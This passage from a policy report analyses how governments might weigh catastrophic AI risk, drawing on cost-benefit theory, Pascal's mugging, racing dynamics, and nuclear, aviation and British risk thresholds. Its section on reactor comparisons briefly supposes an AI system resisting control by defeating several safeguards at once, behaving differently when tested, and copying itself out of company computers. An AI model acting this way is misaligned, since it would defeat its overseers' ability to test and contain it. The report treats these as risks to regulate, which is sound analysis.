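For a 0.5% risk, the share is 83% if λ is 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, and 33% if λ is 100 times. Weitzman considers 100 a fair estimate for one person's life but possibly much too low for civilisation. The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends on λ, and nobody knows its value for civilisation.

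In 2009, Weitzman thought climate change was far more critical than any other danger he listed. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know how often they hit the Earth. By that reasoning, AI is more like climate change than like asteroids.

### When the theorem fails

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, thinks Weitzman's theorem needs very special assumptions. The first is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. If the end of all consumption is extremely but not infinitely bad, the expected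 loss is finite.

The theorem also holds only if the tail is fat enough. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a share *c* of its normal level is proportional to c^a when *c* is small. The expected value of an extra dollar is then finite if *a* is greater than γ. Nordhaus estimated *a* from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all the collapses and 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70%. Both are above the usual γ of 2, so he concludes that history doesn't support the theorem.

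The margin is thinner than Nordhaus suggests. He calculates that if *a* is 3, only people with a γ of at least 4 would face an unlimited loss, but a γ of 3 is enough under the condition above. The estimate of 2.4 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.75. And these countries could still trade with the rest of the world or get its help, which would be impossible in a worldwide disaster.

His most practical criticism is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect how policies compare, however much they add to the expected loss.

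For people alive today, the loss from AI has a limit, because at worst everyone dies. The infinite result therefore doesn't apply, but a weaker version of Weitzman's point does. Leaving extinction out because its probability is speculative amounts to setting that probability to zero. Nordhaus also wants analysts to pay careful attention to extreme events, including "robotic enslavement".

### Maximin when nobody knows the odds

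Both economists assume that analysts can at least write down a probability distribution. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe for which this may be impossible.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) considers what regulators should do under "Knightian uncertainty", when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, suggests that horrific harm from AI may be such a case.

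One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser.

Gardiner uses maximin to defend a form of the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full proof is no reason to delay action against serious harm. In its mild form, the principle only stops officials from using uncertainty as an excuse, which almost anyone could accept. In its strongest form, it forbids an activity until somebody proves it safe, which would stop the development of frontier AI because nobody can supply that proof. Gardiner's version lies in between. It applies to realistic threats that meet three conditions, which he takes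 from the philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk;
- the worst outcome is unacceptable.

Sunstein's main objection concerns the second condition. A precaution that requires almost no sacrifice doesn't need a special rule to justify it, but most real precautions require some. He writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In one of his examples, maximin would ban a new technology that could bring anything from a benefit of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million, because a ban avoids the possible loss.

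Maximin could also bankrupt a society that faces many dangers. If it spent all its money on eliminating one possible catastrophe of unknown probability, it would have nothing left for a very serious danger with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) concludes that the rule is generally bad for regulators to follow because it is likely to reduce well-being.

He still thinks it makes sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the safer choice doesn't give up much. Compulsory testing of AI models fits that description fairly well, because developers could still release most of what they build. A long halt to AI development doesn't fit, unless one expects little benefit from AI.

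Sunstein's conclusion favors more precaution than this test does. He says it is reasonable to take "strong protective measures" against catastrophes of unknown probability, including from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If this leads people to take too many precautions, he says, "so be it". That is easy to accept if the precautions are cheap, but his own objections count against it if the precautions are expensive.

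Sunstein acknowledges that regulators are rarely completely ignorant. They may believe, for example, that a risk is between 1% and 5% without being able to say more. If a measure is worth its cost at 1%, it is worth its cost throughout the range, and regulators don't need maximin to justify it. The choice is harder when a measure is worth its cost only near 5%.

### Waiting when harm is irreversible

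A government can have good reason to adopt a new technology slowly even if it is no more averse to catastrophe than to any other loss. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors using it won't be able to switch back.

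People in the model learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should adopt the technology once

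this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (lifetime loss from being stuck with it)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive (5% in the example), and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back (50%). As μ falls, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

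If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less than keeping that future safe. Both points weigh against the usual argument that delay gives up more when a technology is more powerful.

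The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not recommendations. The starting 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The model counts only output, so it leaves out the lives that faster medical progress might save, which are central to Bostrom's case for speed. It also assumes that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. If they learn about AI's dangers mainly by using AI, small trials would teach them more than waiting would. The model includes only one economy, with no rival that might go ahead in the meantime.

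The model is more persuasive about which precautions to choose. In it, companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A government that knew the likely damage in each sector could correct this with taxes. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked small enough, and leave everyone else free to use it. For AI, that might mean keeping new models out of nuclear command or power grids while offices and schools use them. But this policy wouldn't help much if a system used in an office could escape.

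Precautions can be irreversible too. Weitzman notes that society can't recover money it has sunk into clean energy that turns out to be unnecessary. Similarly, a country that halts AI development for years may not be able to regain its lead.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster deserves attention however unlikely it is, anyone can demand attention by describing a larger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the thought experiment, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) retells it as a conversation with the philosopher Blaise Pascal.

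Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story after Pascal has given away his wallet. The mugger claimed magical powers and offered 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Suppose Pascal thought there was only one chance in 10 quadrillion that this was true. The expected gain was still

10^18 days × 10^(−16) = 100 happy days

which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance a thousand times smaller, the mugger could have offered a thousand times as many days. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the problem closer to real life. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, on the grounds that any everyday action has a minuscule chance of changing humanity's long-term future.

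The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should ignore tiny probabilities, and puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000. A regulator who ignored small risks one company at a time could miss a large combined risk. If each of a million companies ran an independent one-in-a-million risk of causing a disaster, there would be a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

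The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that a big enough prize can make even a minuscule chance worth taking, and that anyone who denies this must accept other conclusions at least as strange. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a story to show how hard this dilemma is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

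Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has about one chance in five billion trillion of giving any extra life. One can accept every swap, which seems reckless, or refuse one at some point, even though it offers a vast gain for a slightly lower chance. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Philosophers haven't agreed on which to choose.

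Officials can make decisions about AI without settling this question, because the published estimates are far from the values that cause the problem. The table shows what a policy would achieve if it removed a tenth of the risk, counting only the eight billion people alive today.

| Extinction risk without the policy | Chance that the policy prevents extinction | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
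| 10% | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

In the last row, the policy is worth about as much as preventing one death. It becomes a great bargain only if future people also count. If there are 10 million billion of them, for example, it saves a million lives in expectation. That argument does resemble the mugger's, but the case for the policy in the first two rows doesn't depend on future people, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is nearly four million times one in a billion. An EA Forum post compares work on such risks to voting, which many people consider worthwhile even though one vote is very unlikely to decide an election.

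The objection can still apply to a policy that would barely reduce a large risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a measure removes only a hundred-millionth of it, the measure has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. But an official who dismisses Hubinger's figure of over 10% as a Pascal's mugging is claiming that the figure is too high by many orders of magnitude, and should give reasons for that.

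### Can precaution raise the risk?

Precautions can also create dangers. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argued in 2023 that bans and pauses are futile because many countries would never give up AI while their adversaries were developing it. He thinks a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He wants the United States to cooperate with other countries against particular threats while matching the abilities of its adversaries.

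In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, which applies whatever China does. They criticise "nonproliferation" policies, which limit powerful AI to a few companies. Such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure, since a flaw in one company's system could affect everyone who depends on it. They also make it harder for outsiders to study the models and build defences, while criminals may get hold of the models anyway. This is a strong objection to licensing schemes and to bans on publishing models' weights, but it hardly applies to a duty to report accidents.

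The argument about China needs more care, because it mixes two dangers. One is that AI kills everyone, and the other is that China gains lasting power over other countries. An example helps to separate them. Suppose the United States and China are racing, the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and either country's system would have a 10% chance of causing extinction. American safety rules halve the danger from an American system, but slow the country so much that its chance of winning falls to 50%. The total risk of extinction becomes

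(50% × 5%) + (50% × 10%) = 7.5%

This is lower than the original 10%, even though China is now much more likely to win. With these numbers, the rules would raise the risk of extinction only if a Chinese system had more than an 18% chance of causing it. Anyone who believes Chinese developers are that much more careless has a good argument against unilateral rules. Otherwise, the argument has to depend on what China would do with its power.

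That can be a reasonable fear. Permanent domination by one government would count as an existential catastrophe under the broader definition, and some people might accept a higher risk of extinction to prevent it. But an American company or government with unmatched AI could also dominate others. The size of the lead also matters. If the lead is about a year, as Trump has said, a rule that delays developers by three weeks can't erase it, but a two-year halt could.

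The usual reply to the China argument is that racing makes AI more dangerous for both sides. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can work faster by taking less care. Each team has a reason to do so, although all of them suffer if the winner's system causes a disaster. In the example above, if both countries adopted the safety rules, the risk would fall to 5% whichever country won.

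Thierer's doubts about cooperation apply here, because each country would need to check that the other was keeping its promise. A government can partly protect itself by making its most burdensome rules conditional on similar rules abroad. Lighter rules don't need this condition because they barely affect the race.

### Several catastrophes at once

Every precaution against AI uses resources that could protect people from something else. *Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone.

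Suppose there are three possible catastrophes. People would give up 20% of their consumption for ever to remove any one of them, and removing it costs 15%. Each project passes its own test. But each payment comes out of what the earlier payments left, so consumption falls to 85%, then 72%, then 61%, and every further sacrifice hurts more. In a simple version of their model with γ at 2, the best number of projects *n* is the one that gives the highest value of

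(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85^n

The value is 1 for no projects, 1.06 for one, 1.08 for two and 1.07 for three. Society should therefore prevent two of the catastrophes and accept the third, even though the third is as bad as the others and costs no more to prevent.

The interaction between programmes matters most when they are expensive. If AI safety took several per cent of national income, officials would have to compare it directly with protection against pandemics and nuclear war. If each programme costs a hundredth of a per cent, the interaction is small enough that officials can judge each one separately.

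### Choosing a policy that works across the range

Decision science hasn't produced an agreed method for dealing with uncertain catastrophes, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). One practical approach is robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, helped develop. Analysts test each policy under many assumptions, so they don't have to agree on one estimate. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails badly and try to improve it. They prefer a policy that does acceptably under almost all the assumptions to one that is ideal if a particular forecast is right.

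The table below gives a small example of expected losses to Americans, in trillions of dollars. The losses include the cost of each policy and use the earlier value of $13 million per life. "Regret" is how much worse a policy does than the best of the three at the same level of risk.

| Policy | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0.44 | 44.2 | 442 | 199 |
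| Testing now, with a pause if the tests find serious danger | 0.50 | 39.9 | 259 | 16 |
| A one-year pause now | 22.2 | 44.1 | 243 | 22 |

All the inputs are assumptions. Testing costs $0.1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. A year's pause removes half the risk and costs $22 trillion, the earlier high estimate for a year without AI's medical benefits. The tests trigger a pause 90% of the time when the risk is 10%, and never when it is 0.01% or 1%.

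An official who is sure that the risk is 0.01% would choose no new rules, though testing with a pause in reserve costs only $56 billion more. An official who follows maximin would compare the worst loss under each of the three policies and pause at once, because that policy's worst loss, $243 trillion, is the smallest. Testing with a pause in reserve is the best policy at 1% and close to the best at the other two risk levels. It therefore has the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most a policy could lose compared with the best choice at the same risk level.

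If the tests detected the 10% danger less than about 86% of the time, pausing at once would instead have the lower maximum regret. The same would be true if a year's delay cost $5 trillion instead of $22 trillion, however good the tests were. But if a pause raised the risk by a tenth instead of halving it, for example by handing the lead to a more careless developer, pausing at once would be the worst of the three policies at every level of risk.

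## How do regulators of other hazards set limits on rare disasters?

Officials can compare AI policies by their costs or regrets without setting a limit on risk, but regulators of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft do set limits, often as numbers. Britain's safety regulator normally treats an industrial activity as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. A 10% chance of extinction from AI within ten years, or roughly 1% a year, would be about 100 times that limit, but the superforecasters' 2022 estimate would fall within it.

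### How probabilities entered nuclear regulation

Early regulators of nuclear power chose a set of serious accidents and required every plant to have equipment that could cope with them. They didn't calculate the chance of a meltdown. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, also wanted to prove to the public that a disaster was very unlikely. It couldn't estimate the probability from past meltdowns because there hadn't been any.

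By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed the fault tree to get around this problem. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers may have plenty of data on those smaller failures even if the disaster has never happened.

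Suppose a reactor overheats if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But suppose the two pumps share a power supply that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The total is then

(1/100 × 1/100) + 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 900

Better pumps would barely improve that figure, but a second power supply would improve it greatly. An event tree works in the other direction, starting from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and following what happens if each safety system works or fails.

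The commission had Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, one of its own staff, apply these methods to reactors. Their study, WASH-1400, took three years and appeared in 1975. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, limited data made the calculations uncertain, but WASH-1400's executive summary hid this uncertainty by presenting very low accident probabilities with confidence.

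Critics fiercely attacked the figures. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, appointed outside reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones". They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. The electricity industry's research institute also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four.

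The NRC accepted the Lewis findings and told its staff to be cautious with such methods. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. The accident showed that the study had found real weaknesses, though not that its probabilities were right. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of the study's methods.

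### What made the numbers usable

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals that compared the risk from reactors with the risks people already faced. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Many in the industry had argued for 1%. The average American then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal meant a risk from the plant of no more than about 1 in 2 million a year.

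The goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits them with influencing its decisions on upgrades to existing plants. The agency used them for rules that would affect many plants and told its staff not to use them to license individual plants.

This restraint made sense because a plant could pass or fail a strict limit depending on how its analysts calculated the risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, pointed to two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The original calculations put the likelihood of an accident about 13 times higher at the newer plant, while later ones put it only twice as high.

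The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made it official policy for staff to use probabilities more widely, but only to complement the older design rules and "defence in depth", which means having several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The policy admits that the methods dealt poorly with operators who take the wrong action and with badly run organisations. It also makes the fair point that the calculations often expose uncertainty that regulators would face even without them.

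Estimates of reactor risk became usable after the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using them to prove that reactors were safe. Engineers used them instead to identify which failures mattered most and which repairs to make first, where an error of a factor of three does much less harm. An official could use estimates of AI risk in the same way, to rank dangers and precautions, without relying on any estimate of the total risk.

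### What level of risk does Britain tolerate?

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first set out its approach for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes three regions of risk. Risktec, a safety consultancy, gives the boundaries that regulators of hazardous industries generally use:

| Yearly risk of death | Member of the public | Worker |
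|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

"As low as reasonably practicable" means that a company in the middle region must keep reducing the risk, even though it is already below the upper limit, until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

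Limits on each person's risk don't prevent large accidents. If a stadium stands next to a chemical plant, each spectator is there for only a few hours a year and so faces a tiny risk, but an explosion during a match could kill hundreds. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* therefore also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once every 5,000 years.

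Regulators agree much less about large accidents than about the risk to one person. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Switzerland's limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times as strict. There is therefore no single standard for judging AI developers.

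### One in a billion per flight hour

American aviation rules set the best-known limit. A failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, past accident rates suggested that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large plane has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they divided the target by 100, which gave a limit of one in every billion flight hours for each failure.

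The limit is therefore less strict than it sounds. If all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, a pilot who flew 1,000 hours a year would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fatal accident from these causes, which is the same as the British limit for a member of the public. Saying that AI must meet a one-in-a-billion standard is a mistake unless the claim specifies which failure the standard covers and over how long.

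Here too, regulators require more than a low probability. The rule, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, also says that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so a manufacturer can't satisfy it by calculating that one essential part will almost never break.

### Paying to look for asteroids

Legislators can also act on a remote risk without setting a limit. In 2005, the US Congress gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least 140 metres across. NASA was already looking for those at least a kilometre across, which hit the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years. By 2011 it had found more than 90% of these larger objects, but it missed the 2020 deadline for the smaller ones by a wide margin.

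Even if every kilometre-wide asteroid that hit the Earth killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would be 1 in 500,000, about a twenty-fifth of the superforecasters' figure for AI. Congress evidently thought such a risk was large enough to deserve public money. But the evidence on asteroids is much better than the evidence on AI, since astronomers know roughly how often asteroids hit the Earth.

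The search was also unusually good value for money. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century, so each discovery lowers the estimated risk. No test of an AI model provides reassurance for nearly that long. Still, the search, which restricted no one's freedom, supports the case for spending money to learn more about a danger before people agree on how large it is.

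### AI estimates on the same scale

Estimates of AI risk cover anything from ten years to a century, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with yearly limits. If the risk is the same every year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1/number of years)

For a 10% risk over ten years, the formula gives 1.05% a year, or about 1 in 100. Everyone dies in an extinction, so each person's yearly risk of death is at least the yearly risk of extinction. The table applies the formula to four of the estimates described earlier.

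| Estimate | Period | Yearly risk | Compared with the British limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026: over 10% | 10 years | Over 1 in 100 | Over 100 times the limit |
| AI researchers, 2023: 5%, including permanent disempowerment | 100 years | About 1 in 2,000 | 5 times the limit |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% | 78 years, to 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | 4 times the limit |
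| Superforecasters in the same tournament: 0.38% | 78 years, to 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | Half the limit |

A regulator that followed the British approach would reach a different verdict depending on whose estimate it used. If it used Hubinger's, it would normally stop the activity until the operators had made it much safer. If it used the superforecasters', it would let work continue only if the companies took every reasonably practicable precaution. The risk would fall in the broadly acceptable region only if it were below about 0.008% by 2100. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% might qualify, depending on the period it covers.

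The superforecasters' 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.75% lies between the two British levels, though its upper end is very close to the limit. The AI experts' interval of 0.49% to 10% runs from about half the limit to 13 times it, so a regulator who trusted them couldn't be sure whether the risk from AI was above or below the limit.

Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years also lowers the annual figure. Someone who expects the danger to be concentrated in the decade when AI systems first surpass people should divide the total by ten instead. The superforecasters' 0.38% then becomes about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit.

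Extinction would also be the largest possible accident, so limits on large accidents are arguably a better comparison. In Britain, the risk of a transport accident that killed 1,000 people was unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 80 billion a year for an accident that killed eight billion. The superforecasters' figure would be almost four million times that limit. However, no regulator designed these limits for human extinction, and no developer could show that a risk was that low. Applied literally, the limit would forbid the technology, as the strongest form of the precautionary principle would.

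### Limits on risk and limits on capability

AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. It might prohibit releasing a model if doing so would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000.

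Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can lead to different decisions about the same model. A model with a dangerous ability that only a few trusted scientists can use may pose less risk than a weaker model that anybody can download. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern the harm itself and let a regulator treat biological and cyber risks consistently. But tests of a model's abilities are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause.

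In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed using a limit on risk to set a limit on a model's abilities. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would pass that limit. Developers would mostly make decisions by testing whether a model had reached that level. Koessler and colleagues thought that estimates of risk should inform these decisions but not settle them until the estimates improved.

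They also worried that a limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. The history of WASH-1400 suggests that they were right to worry, since the agency that paid for the study wanted reassuring probabilities. Regulators could check the companies' estimates or require outside assessors, but they would need a lot of expertise.

Regulators also have to decide what a limit covers. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI limit applied to each model or each company, the total risk could still grow without anyone breaking the limit.

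*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with measuring only the risk a new model adds. Developers use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release may raise the risk by a tenth over the previous one, the risk after 20 releases could be almost seven times its starting level, even though every release stayed within the limit.

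### Who should choose the limit?

Federal regulators, not aircraft manufacturers, set the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures in American aviation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the public should decide how much risk from AI to accept, but that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, based on risks that people routinely accept.

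Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits. But a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk for everybody else, whether or not it has written that level down. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that developers state their own limits for now, after consulting the public. To illustrate, it gives a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. People could then debate whether a stated limit like this is too high.

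AI companies had made little progress on setting limits for rare disasters by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% on setting a risk tolerance. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state the highest probability of such harm that the company would accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by outside researchers, gives advice on how to set thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be.

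Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers still mostly relied on capability thresholds and often left no safety margin for errors in their tests. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, reported that the field hadn't agreed on the best available methods. A government that wanted to put a numerical limit into a rule today would also have to choose the method.

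### Where the comparison with reactors and aircraft fails

WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a kind of nuclear power disaster that had never happened, as estimates of catastrophic risk from AI also do. The main difference is that its engineers knew what a reactor was made of and had at least some data on how often pumps and valves failed.

Researchers can break down some AI risks in a similar way. Ziosi and colleagues describe a ransomware attack in which criminals collect email addresses, write malicious software and send convincing messages. Researchers can test how much time and skill AI saves at each step compared with attacks made without it, and have built nine such models for cyber risks. Loss of control is much harder to break down this way, because nobody has a complete list of the steps or data on how often each one would happen.

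AI also has no settled design. A reactor may run for decades with much the same equipment, so experience at one plant helps engineers assess another. But developers replace AI models within months, and users connect them to new tools after release, so a risk estimate may be out of date before anyone has finished checking it.

The third difference is that AI systems adapt. A fault tree is most reliable when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail and can tell which failures are independent. A capable AI system that was resisting control might defeat several safeguards for the same reason, so their failures would not be independent. Multiplying their separate failure rates, as in the example of the pumps, would then give a figure that was far too low. Models, unlike pumps, may also perform differently when they are being tested.

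*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to adjust the nuclear method to these conditions. Assessors trace how a model's abilities, knowledge and access to the world could each lead to harm. Jackson and colleagues note that this produces broad bands of risk with the assumptions written down, not precise probabilities. Bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they may be too wide to show whether a model is above or below a limit.

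Reactor and aircraft regulators also use design rules, which may be easier to apply to AI than their probability limits. A regulator could require a developer to show that no single failed safeguard would let a model copy itself out of the company's computers or help somebody make a pathogen. The developer would still have to show that no single cause could disable all the safeguards at once, but the two sides wouldn't first have to agree on the probability of extinction.

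## How does expert advice on AI risk reach governments?

Ministers get most of their advice on AI through risk registers, scientific panels, government testing bodies and intelligence agencies, and are unlikely to have read a survey of AI researchers when they choose a risk limit or a design rule. The public versions of this advice describe the danger in words or broad bands, and none of those covered here gives a probability of extinction.

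| Route | Who writes it | Who should use it | How disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk register | The department responsible for each risk, with expert reviewers | Departments and local emergency planners | Mostly hidden behind one score per risk |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Any government, though none has to respond | A description of the rival views |
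| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | Ministers | A statement of how uncertain the researchers are |
| US Annual Threat Assessment | The intelligence agencies | Congress | Mostly hidden behind one agreed text |

### Where AI sits on Britain's risk register

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Each risk belongs to a department, which scores its impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then review the scores, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

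The department scores a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the Cabinet Office defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after discounting highly unlikely variations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one scenario in which attackers put destructive software into a water company's control systems, and recovery takes several months.

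Likelihood has five bands, which Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency-planning forum, sets at below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact also has five levels, and in the 2023 national register the top level for deaths started at just over 1,000. Human extinction would therefore get the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,001 people.

The table below puts four of the published AI estimates on the likelihood scale, assuming that the risk is the same every year.

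| Estimate | Chance within five years | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | Lowest |
| AI experts in the same tournament: 3% by 2100 | Just under 0.2% | Lowest |
| AI researchers, 2023: 5% within 100 years, including permanent disempowerment | 0.26% | Second lowest |
| Hubinger, 2026: over 10% within ten years | Over 5% | Second highest |

The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of eight but fall in the same probability band. Assuming a constant risk also hides a bigger problem with looking only five years ahead. Someone who expects no danger before 2035 and a great deal afterwards would put the five-year probability at zero, which would give no reason to include the risk in the register.

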